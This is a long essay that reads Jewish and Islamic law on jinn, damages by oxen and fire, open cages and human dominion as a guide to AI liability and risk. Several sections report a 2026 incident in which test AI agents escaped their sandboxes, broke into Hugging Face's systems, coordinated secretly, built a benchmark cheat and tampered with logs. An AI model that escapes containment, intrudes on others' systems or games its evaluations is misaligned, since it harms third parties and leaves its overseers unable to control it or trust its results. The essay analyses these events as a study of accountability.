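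Muhammad Shafi (d. 1976), a leading Pakistani mufti, allowed people to master jinn with God's names or verses of the Qur'an for protection from harm, but not for profit. He reasoned that a jinni is free and that putting it to work without a legal right enslaves it. Navon makes a similar charge against Anthropic, though Shafi had no doubt that jinn have minds. Saudi Arabia's Permanent Committee for fatwas forbids seeking help from jinn even to diagnose an illness. It classes this as *shirk*, giving others what belongs to God, and cites Qur'an 72:6, about people who sought refuge with jinn and only ended up worse off.

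Halakha has a smaller version of the dispute. Karo's Shulchan Aruch (Yoreh De'ah 179) forbids working through demons but mentions an opinion that people may ask them about stolen goods. In a Talmudic story that Sefaria collects, Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai accepts a demon's offer of help against a Roman decree, though he weeps that he was not sent an angel. The demon possesses the emperor's daughter and leaves when Shimon tells it to. He has no chain or ring to control it, so he relies on its goodwill.

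### Jinn as subjects of the law

Shafi's objection makes sense only if jinn have legal standing, and Muslim jurists gave them one. The fullest treatment is *Akam al-marjan fi ahkam al-jann*, a book on the rulings that concern jinn by Badr al-Din al-Shibli (d. 1367), a Hanafi judge in Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon. He quotes 'Abd al-Jabbar, who knew of no disagreement among theologians that God's commands bind jinn too, though he had heard that some literalists thought jinn act under compulsion. 'Abd al-Jabbar cited the Qur'an, where God condemns devils and threatens them with punishment. He reasoned that God does this only to those who could have obeyed but did not.

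Other rulings follow from this one. Al-Shibli held that jinn can make up a congregation for prayer, relying on a report that two of them once prayed behind Muhammad. Three and a half centuries later, Ashkenazi concluded that a golem does not count toward a minyan. The Egyptian Hanafi Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563), who used al-Shibli's book, wrote that killing a jinni without just cause is as unlawful as killing a human being. A jinni can lose that protection, however. In a hadith about snakes in the houses of Medina, some of which may be jinn who have accepted Islam, Muhammad tells people to warn a snake for three days and to kill it if it appears after that.

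So Muslim jurists, unlike Ashkenazi, never made human birth a condition of legal standing. They do require understanding and will, but if a machine seemed to have both, that alone would not put it in the position of the jinn. Jurists know that jinn have duties because God addresses them in the Qur'an, and he does not address machines there. If a jurist did extend this standing to AI, people would have a reason to warn a system before destroying it, but they could still act against a dangerous one.

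### Solomon's spirits and AI

Comparisons between AI and summoned spirits are common. *A Demon in a Box?*, in the MIT Press Reader, notes that Elon Musk compared creating AI to summoning a demon, and that Nick Bostrom compared it to creating a genie to stress the importance of getting one's commands right. Few writers draw on Solomon's story itself. In *The Golem, the Djinni, and ChatGPT*, Inloes (2025) looks for metaphors other than a demon or demigod, and asks whether ChatGPT is "a pricey talisman". Unlike a jinni, a talisman is made by people.

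*Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (Williams, 2024) starts from Solomon. Williams, a philosopher of technology at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, thinks AI researchers set out to make angels, pure intellects that carry out human will, but made something more like bound djinn. He suggests that djinn may be fulfilling their captors' wishes as thoroughly as they would their own, rather than twisting them, and that the captors have failed to grasp what they asked for. He applies this to systems that produce prejudiced results because people trained them on a prejudiced society.

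Gittin 68b, which Williams cites, offers one good example, in which Solomon asks a demon to explain its superiority and gets an exact demonstration. But the spirits in the Talmud and the Qur'an generally do what their master means, and wishes that betray the wisher are found instead in the *Arabian Nights* and later stories influenced by it. Williams also distrusts talk of runaway machines because he thinks it lets companies claim great power for their products while disclaiming responsibility for them.

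Katherine Dee's November 2025 essay in *The Spectator*, *What Islam can teach us about AI*, compares AI to the jinn in the Qur'anic story who mistook Solomon's corpse for a watchful king, since both are fast and powerful but cannot see what an insect can. Such systems, she writes, "may prove most dangerous when human authority weakens". She concludes that perfect control may be impossible, and that people should learn to live beside AI, with boundaries, as Muslims have long lived beside jinn.

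Her comparison illustrates blindness better than it predicts danger, because in the Qur'an the jinn's blindness keeps them working. Coexistence is also easier to recommend with jinn than with AI. Muslims believe that God created the jinn, limited what they can do, and taught people words that drive them off, but nobody has given such assurances about machines.

Dee treats Solomon's control as a model that eventually failed, but that control was a miracle, not a method that others can improve. The Name subdues Ashmedai because God's authority is behind it, and the jinn work with God's permission. An AI laboratory that copied every visible part of Solomon's arrangements would have no reason to expect the same result.

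Two parts of the Talmudic story need no miracle. Benaiah captures Ashmedai by finding out what he drinks and reaching it without touching the seal that Ashmedai checks. The Sanhedrin exposes Ashmedai by separately questioning people who deal with the king and comparing their answers. Inspectors could use either method on a machine. But what the court learns is not enough to remove Ashmedai, so it has to send Solomon in with the Name.

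## Who answers for the harm: ox, fire, slave and open cage

Jewish and Islamic law both have detailed rules on who is liable when something a person owns or sets in motion causes damage. In the Qur'an (21:78–79), Solomon, who commanded the jinn, judges such a case after sheep stray into a field at night. According to the commentators, his father David awarded the sheep to the owner of the ruined crop, while Solomon awarded him only their milk and wool until the shepherd had restored the field. Both kings held the owner of the animals liable. Jurists can now try these rules on a real case, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's computers.

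### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main driver was an unreleased research model.

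Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents coordinating the attack for several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheats, partly by tampering with logs. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and covered 7–13 July, a period OpenAI chose, so their report is weaker evidence about earlier events.

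The events before the break-in matter legally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that OpenAI traced the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI denies that the models had any malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's report and also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

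### Ox, pit and fire

Bava Kamma, the Talmud's main tractate on damages, opens with four categories of damage: the ox, the pit, fire and *maveh*. Rav took *maveh* to mean a person, and Samuel took it to mean an animal that eats crops. According to the Mishnah, the four belong together because each tends to do damage and somebody has a duty to guard it.

The rabbis distinguish three ways an ox does damage. It gores in order to hurt, eats a neighbour's crop for its own benefit, and tramples things as it walks, with no aim. If an ox with no established record gores, its owner pays half the damage, and the victim can collect only up to the value of the ox. After three gorings the ox is forewarned (*mu'ad*), and the owner pays in full from his own property (Exodus 21:35–36). Eating and trampling are normal for cattle, so the owner pays in full even the first time if the damage happens on the victim's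 land.

According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve a test, so the break-in resembles eating more than goring. A rabbi could therefore hold OpenAI liable for full damages on a first offence. OpenAI could reply that a test agent does not normally break into another company, so the rules on goring apply and it owes only half damages. The warning signs weaken that reply, but they do not formally make the agents forewarned. The Talmud requires witnesses to testify before a court in the owner's presence (24a), and signs that a company's staff overlooked are not testimony. The Mishnah also rules that an ox forewarned for one kind of victim is not forewarned for another, so earlier escapes within OpenAI's own network might not make the agents forewarned for attacks on outsiders.

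OpenAI might owe nothing under the rules on goring. The Talmud treats the half payment as a fine, and a person who admits to an offence does not have to pay the fine for it. Nevins infers that the owner of an autonomous vehicle who reports an accident might also be exempt, and OpenAI has published an account of what its models did. In any case, rabbinic courts today lack the ordination needed to impose fines.

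The category of the pit covers a hazard that stays in place until somebody falls in. An unrepaired weakness in shared software is a fair modern equivalent. But the rabbis read the verse about an ox or donkey falling into a pit (Exodus 21:33) as excluding damage to objects, so Hugging Face could recover nothing for its systems under this category.

Fire fits better, because it spreads beyond the place where someone lit it. Rabbi Yohanan held that a person answers for his fire as he answers for his arrow, while Resh Lakish held that he answers for it as for his property (22a). On Yohanan's view, the spread of the fire is the person's own act. If it burns someone, he must also pay for pain, medical care, lost work and humiliation, which the owner of an ox need not do. The Talmud adds that if a wall would have stopped the fire but fell for an unrelated reason, "his arrows have run out", meaning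 that the spread no longer counts as his act. He then pays only if he could have rebuilt the wall and failed to. OpenAI's agents broke through the wall themselves, so on Yohanan's view their reaching Hugging Face was still OpenAI's own act.

The rabbis also disputed how far a fire lit on one's own land must travel before the person who lit it is excused. Rabbi Eliezer said sixteen cubits and Rabbi Akiva fifty, but Rabbi Simeon said it depends on the fire (61b). Under Simeon's rule, precautions that were adequate for one AI model may be negligent for a stronger one. The comparison still understates the danger, because an AI agent, unlike a fire, may search for gaps in the barriers around it.

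A break-in also causes a type of loss that halakha handles badly. When someone lowers the value of a thing without visibly changing it, the law doesn't treat this as damage in the strict sense, though the rabbis made deliberate offenders pay. If an intruder copies a company's files, the company may have no visible damage to show. Aharon Lichtenstein (1933–2015), a leading Modern Orthodox rabbi whom Nevins quotes, warned that a brilliant thief could commit a perfect robbery by indirect means and owe nothing. He urged the major authorities of the day to close the gap by decree.

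### The breached fence

Sometimes a third person lets the animal out. Rabbi Joshua lists four people who are liable under the laws of heaven although a human court cannot make them pay. One is the person who breaches a fence in front of someone else's animal (55b). The Talmud explains that the fence must already have been shaky, because whoever breaks a sound one owes at least for the fence. Maimonides applies the rule to the damage the animal then does, and if the fence was sound, he holds whoever broke it liable in court.

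Nobody outside OpenAI let its agents out, and a company that lowers its own safeguards is like an owner who opens his own pen. The breached fence better fits a thief who steals a model and releases it, or a user who strips the protections from one. If those protections were already flimsy, a court might not hold him liable, although he would still have to answer to God.

The Talmud has a similar rule for someone who sends a fire with a person who lacks legal competence, such as a child. The sender is exempt in court but liable before heaven. If the messenger is competent, the messenger is liable. Resh Lakish, in the name of Hezekiah, limited the sender's exemption to handing over a glowing coal that the messenger has to fan, and held the sender liable for handing over a flame. Rabbi Yohanan exempted the sender in both cases (59b). An agent that its developers built to find and exploit weaknesses,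 and then ran with reduced safeguards, looks more like the flame than the coal.

### The slave who has a mind

In Mishnah Yadayim 4:7 the Sadducees, a Jewish party of the late Second Temple period, object to a ruling of their rivals, the Pharisees, that a man pays for damage by his ox or donkey but not for damage by his slave. They argue that a man pays for his ox even though he has no duty to make it keep the commandments, so he should surely pay for his slave, whose observance is his responsibility. The Pharisees answer that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. If the master were liable, a slave whom he had angered could set fire to another man's grain and leave his master to pay.

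The reply is that a being with a mind of its own can bear the blame for what it does, and that making the owner pay would give that being a way to hurt him. Under another Mishnah, the slave must pay the debt if he later gains his freedom (Bava Kamma 8:4), but until then the victim gets nothing.

A company that persuaded a rabbinic court that its agents had minds would therefore improve its legal position. If Anthropic came to share the belief that Navon attributes to it, it would face his charge of keeping slaves, but it could also cite Yadayim against claims by anyone Claude had harmed. The Sadducees have the better argument for current AI. Developers shape a model's conduct in training far more closely than any master shaped a slave's, and nobody has shown that a model acts to bankrupt its owner. Still, the possibility of spite would be another reason not to let a model run up debts in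 its maker's name.

Islamic law reaches a different result for slaves. When a slave injures someone, the master must either hand him over to the victim or pay in his place. Applied to AI, the first option would mean OpenAI surrendering the model to Hugging Face. This would spread a dangerous system without repairing any of the harm.

### Nevins on acts that machines do for their owners

Nevins holds people responsible for a machine's acts, starting from the law of agency. A person's agent normally acts in that person's place, but the Talmud holds that there is no agency for a transgression, so an agent who steals on someone's orders is liable himself. In Bava Metzia 10b the rabbis consider a courtyard, which can acquire goods for its owner. Ravina says the person who gave the order escapes liability only if the agent is subject to the prohibition, and Rav Sama says only if the agent could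 have refused. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable.

Nevins concludes that a machine is like the courtyard, and that whipping a car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. He holds liable whichever person is most responsible for the particular act, and expects designers, manufacturers, sellers and users to share the burden. The question of which person is liable hardly arises in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI designed the models, set the task and ran the test. Whether a machine meets Rav Sama's condition is less clear than it was in 2019. At least one of the agents judged the attack malicious and declined to take part, which looks like an ability to refuse, though it may show only that the same training produces different outputs.

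In 2018, two Orthodox rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, reached a more lenient result for people who ride in autonomous cars. They relied on a distinction drawn by Nahmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish scholar, between an ox under the yoke, which is a tool in the ploughman's hands, and a donkey that carries a load but walks of its own accord. They reasoned that a car that picks its own route is like the donkey, so its actions are not the rider's. They also cited the Talmud's discussion of a man who releases water that drowns someone. If the water strikes the victim directly, the man has killed him, but if it reaches the victim only after flowing on, the death is attributed to a "second force". They concluded that riders owe nothing for failures they couldn't have anticipated.

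Nevins admires this analysis but finds it too narrow, because it doesn't settle whether the machine is an extension of its owner or an independent actor. Under the law of agency, the person remains liable because the machine has no will, but under the law of damages, the machine's independence reduces the person's liability. Sprung and Malka's argument would not help OpenAI much, because it excuses people who had no reason to expect an accident.

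Nevins treats asking a smart machine to do forbidden work on the Sabbath much like asking a non-Jew to do it. He holds that rabbinic law prohibits the request, but he lets illness, frailty or human dignity override the prohibition. He also permits services arranged beforehand, provided they do not spoil the character of the day.

### Life and death in cars, medicine and war

Nevins rules that people must supervise AI systems and authorise any lethal act, whether in transport, medicine or war. He allows medical systems to inform and advise, but leaves life-and-death decisions to a human being.

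For cars, Nevins draws on two Talmudic cases. In the first, two men in the desert have enough water for one to survive, and Rabbi Akiva rules that the man holding the flask may drink it, because his own life comes first. In the second, a man whose town's ruler has threatened to kill him unless he murders somebody asks Rava what to do. Rava tells him to die rather than kill, since he has no reason to think his blood redder than the other man's. Nevins concludes from both cases that a car should first avoid any collision, then avoid death and serious injury even at the cost of property. If a death is unavoidable, the car may protect its own passengers while doing all it can to reduce the danger to others, but it may never set out to kill.

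Nevins makes an exception to the requirement of human authorisation where the delay would itself endanger life. In a crash there is never time to ask, so in practice the car decides. Commanders make the same argument for autonomous weapons, but Nevins rejects it. His main position is that nobody should use such weapons against human targets at all, and that at the least the laws of war should forbid an attack on people without specific human permission. Otherwise commanders could deploy machines without answering for the result. He accepts systems that shoot down missiles or block malicious software. His distinction between cars and weapons is defensible, because a car's emergency system is meant to save everyone, while these weapons are meant to kill the people they target.

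He mentions a 1983 case in which Soviet sensors falsely reported five incoming American nuclear missiles, and an officer who suspected an error looked for radar confirmation before raising the alarm. This part of his responsum bears on the fourth step of the catastrophic-risk argument, since it deals with restraining the machine before it does harm.

### Direct and indirect causes in Islamic law

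Muslim jurists distinguish the direct causer (*mubashir*), whose own act does the harm, from the indirect causer (*mutasabbib*), whose act leads to it. Under Article 888 of the Ottoman Majalla, a civil code of the 1870s based on Hanafi law, someone who cuts the cord of a hanging lamp destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly.

A direct causer pays even if he meant no harm (Article 92), but an indirect causer pays only if his conduct was deliberate or wrongful (Articles 93 and 924). When the two act together, the direct causer pays (Article 90). For example, if one man digs a well in the road and another throws an animal into it, the man who threw the animal pays. The law also makes someone who throws a stone pay for the window it breaks, whether or not theologians hold that he "acquires" the stone's flight.

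According to a hadith in al-Bukhari and Muslim, injury by a dumb beast carries no liability, and Article 94 applies this to whatever animals do of their own accord. But most jurists outside the Hanafi school make owners pay for crops that their animals eat at night, when the owners should have penned them. Under Article 929, an owner pays if he watches his animal eat another person's property and does not stop it, or if he leaves a goring bull or biting dog loose after a neighbour tells him to tie it up.

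This is close to the forewarned ox, but a single warning from a neighbour is enough and no court has to hear it. Article 928 sets the same condition for a leaning wall. The owner pays when it falls if someone had warned him that it was about to fall and he had time to take it down but didn't. OpenAI had signs of its own, but the Majalla's condition is a warning from somebody else. It would be more reasonable to count the company's own evidence, since the neighbour's warning matters because it gives the owner knowledge, though a strict Hanafi might insist that the warning come from someone else.

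If there was no warning, the case depends on whether software counts as an animal. If it does, OpenAI can invoke the hadith, but if it is only a tool, whoever runs it has no such defence.

### The open cage

Jurists disagree over whether a person who opens a cage owes the owner the price of the bird if it flies away. Abu Hanifa and his pupil Abu Yusuf held that he owes nothing. Al-Kasani (d. 1191) explains that a bird is a living thing with a choice, so its flight is its own act. In the same way, a man who unchains another's slave does not pay if the slave runs away. Abu Hanifa's other leading pupil, Muhammad al-Shaybani, held the person who opened the cage liable. He reasoned that birds fly by nature when they find a way out, so opening the cage is like slitting a skin full of oil. Article 922 of the Majalla follows al-Shaybani.

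The Maliki and Hanbali schools also require the man who opened the cage to pay. In the Shafi'i school, he pays if the bird flies off at once. If it sits for a while and then flies, he owes nothing unless he startled it, because the pause suggests that the bird decided for itself.

By Abu Hanifa's reasoning, a developer owes less the more a system chooses for itself, which rewards people for building things they cannot control. Al-Shaybani asks what the creature predictably does when it finds an opening. OpenAI fares poorly by that standard, since its agents had been breaking out of test environments for weeks. The Shafi'i test of time works less well for software than for birds, because a system that waits before it acts may have been working on a plan, and its developers may have had more time to notice.

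The analogy isn't exact, because in the textbook case the owner loses his bird, while in the AI case what escapes harms strangers. The dispute is still useful because it concerns whether a creature's own movement breaks the link between the harm and the person who made it possible.

### What Muslim scholars now propose

AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) apply this law to generative AI in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research body. They argue that an AI system can be neither a direct nor an indirect causer, because only morally accountable people can be either. Liability therefore falls on the programmer, the deployer or the user, depending on how the harm arose. They compare developers to physicians, whom Islamic law trusted with people's lives and held liable for foreseeable harm. They also note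 that a person can be sinful without being legally liable, which was Rabbi Joshua's view of the man who breached the fence.

They reject the comparison with a trained dog that does damage by accident. A dog has instincts, whereas developers can constrain software with guardrails, layers of verification and human approval. They place the fault in the decision to deploy immature systems in live, risky settings, often for speed or profit.

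The Hugging Face incident partly supports AbuTaleb and colleagues. According to a heading in OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, so OpenAI had a means of restraint that it was not using. But the models also got past controls that were in place, as a dog can escape its owner's restraints. The agents did the damage during a test, before any release, so a rule about deployment would not cover it. A rule based on what developers can constrain would also not cover a system that no one knows how to constrain. They would need to add that running such a system is itself the wrongful act, as al-Shaybani says of opening the cage.

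Some jurists are considering whether the system itself could be liable. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a study of whether to grant AI legal personality. Legal personality need not imply a mind, since Muslim jurists already allow a charitable endowment to own property and owe debts. But an endowment has assets to pay with. An AI system without assets could not compensate its victims, who would be in the same position as the victim of a slave under the Pharisees' ruling. Any proposal for AI personality would therefore have to include a fund or compulsory insurance.

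### When nobody is left to pay

Under most of these rules, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face for the damage to Hugging Face's systems. This follows from al-Shaybani's view of the cage, Yohanan's view of fire, and the proposals of Nevins and of AbuTaleb and colleagues. The remaining disputes are over the amount owed and over losses that leave no visible trace.

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for 100 million dollars' worth of computing power, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. On 29 September 2026 a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The group admits that it was not a victim and asks the court to order OpenAI to keep its technology out of other people's systems unless it has permission.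 Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, which is in effect a claim that the ox was forewarned. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

The law of damages bears on the third step of the catastrophic-risk argument, loss of control. Jurists in both traditions assumed that animals escape and fires spread, and they mostly held that an owner who loses control is still responsible. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to take care, but only up to the value of what they own. A company that would go bankrupt after a large disaster loses nothing more if the disaster is ten times larger.

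At the fourth step the remedy fails altogether, because compensation needs a surviving victim or heir, a court and somebody able to pay. Rabbi Eliezer held that the only way to guard a forewarned ox is with a knife (45b). Slaughtering the ox would prevent further harm, but an ox becomes forewarned only after earlier, smaller harms, so one whose first goring killed everyone would never be forewarned.

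The Mishnah counts the wolf, the lion, the bear, the leopard and the snake as forewarned, or known to be dangerous, even before they have hurt anyone. In Sanhedrin 1:4, Rabbi Eliezer praises whoever is first to kill such an animal, while Rabbi Akiva requires a trial before twenty-three judges. Resh Lakish thought Rabbi Eliezer meant only animals that had already killed someone, because these species can be tamed and owned. Rabbi Yohanan thought he meant any of them, because they cannot be tamed (15b). A rabbi who wanted to apply this dispute to highly capable AI would first have to find out from engineers whether they know how to tame it.

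## Dominion, vicegerency and taskhir as reasons to build

The law of damages assumes that somebody already owns a dangerous thing. Whether people should make such things is a separate question, on which both scriptures seem to favour the maker. In Genesis, God tells the first human beings to fill the earth and subdue it. In the Qur'an, he makes whatever is in the heavens and on the earth serviceable to humankind. Religious writers have used these verses to defend medicine, industry and space travel, and some now cite them when writing about AI.

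### Subduing the earth

In Genesis 1:28 God blesses the first man and woman and tells them to multiply, fill the earth, subdue it, and rule over the fish, the birds and every living thing that moves. Se‘adya Ga’on, in his tenth-century commentary *On Genesis*, read the verse as a list of techniques. He took "rule" to cover fetters, bridles, cages and hunting weapons. From "of the sea" he derived pulleys that raise water, dams that drive mills, and galleys that carry thousands of men. From "of the sky" he derived instruments for measuring the hours, and from other phrases mines, fortresses, saws, ink and beehives. On this reading, an inventor only works out what the blessing already contained. Nearly everything on the list is either an inert tool or an animal that people have restrained or trained.

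Nahmanides put the point more harshly, explaining "rule" as the rule of a master over a servant, with a strong hand, and including uprooting, demolishing and digging for copper. God, he wrote, gave people power to do as they wish with the animals. *The Story of Creation and our Ecological Crisis*, a lecture from the Israeli rabbinical academy Yeshivat Har Etzion, describes this as a relationship of unbridled exploitation, incompatible with moral responsibility for the world. That is a fair account of those two comments, but in them Nahmanides was explaining what the words mean. Elsewhere, on Leviticus 19:2, he wrote that a person can be a scoundrel while keeping within the letter of the Torah.

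The lecture also quotes Maimonides, who held that Genesis 1:28 describes a nature God implanted in people. He denied that people exist in order to rule the animals. If he was right, the verse is not an order, and anyone who cites it as a commission to build has misread it.

Obadiah Sforno, a sixteenth-century Italian commentator whom Sefaria's *Parashat Bereishit* sets beside Nahmanides, read the command to subdue the earth as telling people to use their intellect to keep wild animals out of the places where they live. People gain authority over the animals by doing this, so dominion, on his reading, consists largely of containment. By Sforno's standard, OpenAI had lost its dominion over the agents that got out of their sandboxes in July 2026, however skillfully it had made them.

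### Loaves, garments and an unfinished world

In a rabbinic homily, Sefaria's *Midrash Tanchuma Buber, Tazria.7*, the Roman governor whom the rabbis called Tyrannus Rufus asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are more beautiful. Akiva answers that human works are. Rufus asks whether Akiva could make anything like the heavens and the earth. Akiva says he will discuss only things that are usual among people, not things above mortals over which they "have no control". He sends for ears of wheat and white loaves, then for bundles of flax and garments from Beth-shean, and asks whether the loaves and garments aren't more beautiful.

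Rufus has been leading up to circumcision, as Akiva guessed. He asks why men are not born circumcised if God wants them to be. Akiva replies that babies are also born with the umbilical cord attached, and their mothers cut it. God leaves some things for people to finish, and gave Israel the commandments to refine its people. Akiva sets aside the heavens because people cannot make them, so his remark about control is not a rule against making something that might escape human control. But his argument does depend on examples of things that serve their makers, such as a loaf, which is finer than wheat because people can eat it.

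In *Majesty and Humility*, Soloveitchik (1978) bases his account of human ambition on the idea that God purposely left creation incomplete so that human beings could become co-creators and kings. Joseph B. Soloveitchik (1903–1993) was the leading thinker of American Modern Orthodoxy, and he first gave this essay as a lecture in 1973, a few months after the last Moon landing. In a footnote he contrasts Judaism with the view of Christian theologians who disapprove of attempts to reach the stars, and calls such attempts ethically warranted. He considers victory over a hostile environment a moral goal, provided that people use moral means.

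In *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965), Soloveitchik reads the two creation stories in Genesis as portraits of two human types. Adam the first, whom God makes in his image and tells to subdue the earth, seeks dignity through mastery. Adam the second, whom God forms from dust, seeks a relationship with God. Zion's *Tikkun Olam as the Mastery of Nature* quotes the passage saying that people who died helplessly of yellow fever had no claim to dignity, while those who build hospitals and find treatments do. Soloveitchik adds in the same passage that mastery makes it possible to act responsibly.

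Both Adams live in every person, and to reject either is to disapprove of God's plan. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Lonely Man of Faith (4a)* infers that technical achievement has a value of its own, as long as it stays within halakha, so nobody has to justify a satellite by the Torah lessons it could broadcast. This gives technology more support than the rule that whatever the law has not prohibited is permitted. Anyone who accepts it has a religious reason to want AI research to succeed, and needs a good argument for giving that research up.

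### What God has made serviceable

The nearest Qur'anic counterpart is taskhir, the teaching that God has made the heavens and earth serviceable to human beings. God makes ships, rivers, the sun and moon, and night and day serve people in 14:32–33, and whatever is in the heavens and on the earth in 31:20 and 45:13. Because people do not command the sun, classical commentators generally understood these verses to mean that God directs created things for people's benefit. Al-Raghib al-Isfahani, an eleventh-century lexicographer, defined taskhir as driving a thing by force to its particular purpose, which in these verses is done by God.

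Modern readers often give people the active role in taskhir. They reason that if everything in the heavens and the earth is serviceable, Muslims ought to find out how to use it, and Qur'an 45:13 ends by commending those who reflect. This is a good argument for science, but it doesn't show that people are entitled to control everything God has made useful, or that they will be able to.

Qur'an 43:13 gives a prayer for people who have mounted an animal or boarded a ship. They are to glorify the God who made it serviceable to them and admit that they could not have subdued it themselves. Many Muslims recite these words in cars and aeroplanes. The Qur'an uses the same verb when God puts the wind and the devils at Solomon's service, so taskhir can extend to beings with wills of their own, though that was a grant to one king.

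### Deputy or successor

Vicegerency rests on Qur'an 2:30, where God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on the earth. They ask whether he will put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood. He answers that he knows what they do not, and then teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels cannot recite.

The word *khalifa* can mean someone who acts in another's place or someone who comes after another. Al-Tabari (d. 923), whose commentary collects the early opinions, reports several. In one, human beings succeed the jinn, who lived on the earth before them, spilled blood on it and lost it. In another, each human generation succeeds the last. In a third, Adam and those who obey God stand in for God by judging justly among his creatures. Elsewhere in the Qur'an, the plural often suggests succession, as when the people of 'Ad are successors to the people of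 Noah (7:69). But David becomes a *khalifa* in order to judge between people (38:26), which sounds more like an office.

The jurist al-Mawardi (d. 1058) reports that most scholars would not let a ruler call himself God's *khalifa* (deputy), because only someone who is absent or dies needs a replacement, and God is never absent and never dies. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, is said to have refused the title and called himself the *khalifa* of God's messenger. Ibn Taymiyya also rejected the idea of a deputy of God. The mystic Ibn al-'Arabi (d. 1240) embraced it, and most modern preachers and translators accept a less mystical version of it.

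The choice between "deputy" and "successor" affects what a Muslim can argue from the verse. A deputy has delegated authority and a task, so a writer can argue that God wants human beings to develop the earth on his behalf. The deputy must also keep to his instructions and account for what he does. A successor only comes after someone else, which gives him no particular task. His position is also less secure. God says in 10:14 that he made people successors to see how they would act, and in 6:133 that he could remove them and have whatever he wills succeed them.

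The deputy reading therefore gives a builder more encouragement than the successor reading, which gives more reason for worry. On the successor reading, people hold the earth because its earlier inhabitants ruined it, and the word does not guarantee that people will be the last to hold it.

### Science as a religious duty

Muslim scholars held that building could be an obligation long before modern Europe influenced them. The Hanafi jurist al-Jassas (d. 981) inferred that farming and construction are duties from Qur'an 11:61, where God settles people on the earth to cultivate it. Al-Ghazali counted medicine, arithmetic, agriculture and weaving as communal obligations, which some members of a community must take up so that the rest are free of blame.

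Muhammad Abduh (d. 1905), the reforming grand mufti of Egypt, gave vicegerency a much wider scope. His disciple Rashid Rida (d. 1935) published Abduh's lectures on the Qur'an and continued the commentary after his death. Commenting on 2:30, Abduh argues that angels and animals have fixed capacities, whereas human beings start out weak and ignorant but can learn without any known limit, which makes them fit to be God's deputies. As evidence he cites human achievements such as making barren land fertile and breeding new varieties of animals and fruit. He holds that God creates the new fruit by human hands, which keeps the Ash'ari language of acquisition while still praising human work. Other scholars have objected to some interventions of this kind as altering God's creation.

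In Qur'an 8:60 God tells the believers to prepare whatever force they can against their enemies. Rida concluded that Muslims of his day must manufacture guns, tanks, aircraft and warships, and must study the sciences they depend on, because whatever a duty requires is itself a duty.

A government could apply the same reasoning to AI, which would lead to an arms race, since each side's preparations oblige the other to do more. But Rida's premise limits this reasoning, because the force is meant to protect the community, and a weapon that its owners cannot control does not reliably do that.

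The poet and philosopher Muhammad Iqbal (d. 1938) interpreted the names that God taught Adam as concepts, which people use to understand the world and gain power over it. In *The Reconstruction of Religious Thought in Islam* he writes that God becomes a co-worker with human beings who take the initiative, and compares the scientific study of nature to prayer. In one of his Persian poems, man makes an argument similar to Akiva's, telling God that God made the night and man made the lamp, and that God made clay and man made the cup. Earlier in the poem, though, God complains that he made iron in the earth and man turned it into swords and guns. Iqbal also thought that power without vision becomes destructive, so it would be unfair to quote him only in support of ambition.

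### Limits inside the same doctrines

God puts Adam in the garden "to work it and keep it" (Genesis 2:15), and teachers often contrast this verse with Nahmanides' view, as Sefaria's *Dominion vs. Stewardship* does. Halakha uses the same Hebrew verb for looking after someone else's property, and it holds even an unpaid guardian liable for negligence. An article from My Jewish Learning compares human beings to craftsmen who work for a wage on raw material that God owns, including nature, society and the human intellect. Under the ruling the article follows, a craftsman never acquires what he makes and must guard it from damage for the owner. By this reasoning, an AI developer would have no right to risk damaging his own model, let alone the society around it.

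A midrash retold by My Jewish Learning comes closest to the fourth step of the catastrophic-risk argument. God shows Adam the Garden of Eden and tells him not to spoil and destroy the world, because there will be nobody to repair it afterwards. The warning is about irreversible damage, and God gives it to the person who has just received dominion.

The ban on wanton destruction is better known but less useful. It comes from Deuteronomy 20:19, which forbids an army besieging a city to cut down its fruit trees. Maimonides extends it to anyone who wastefully breaks vessels, tears clothes or ruins food, but he lets an owner fell a fruit tree that damages other property or is worth more as timber. The ban therefore covers waste and vandalism, and a company that builds a dangerous system for an understandable purpose isn't obviously doing either.

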